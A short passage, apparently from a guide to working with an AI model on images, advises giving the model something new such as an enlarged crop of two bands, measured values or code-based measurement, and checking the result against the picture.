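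For images, the request should give the model something new. The user can upload an enlarged crop of the two bands, supply the measured values, or let the model measure the picture with code, which worked well on *VIALS*. She should still check the result against the picture, because the code's measurements can also be wrong.
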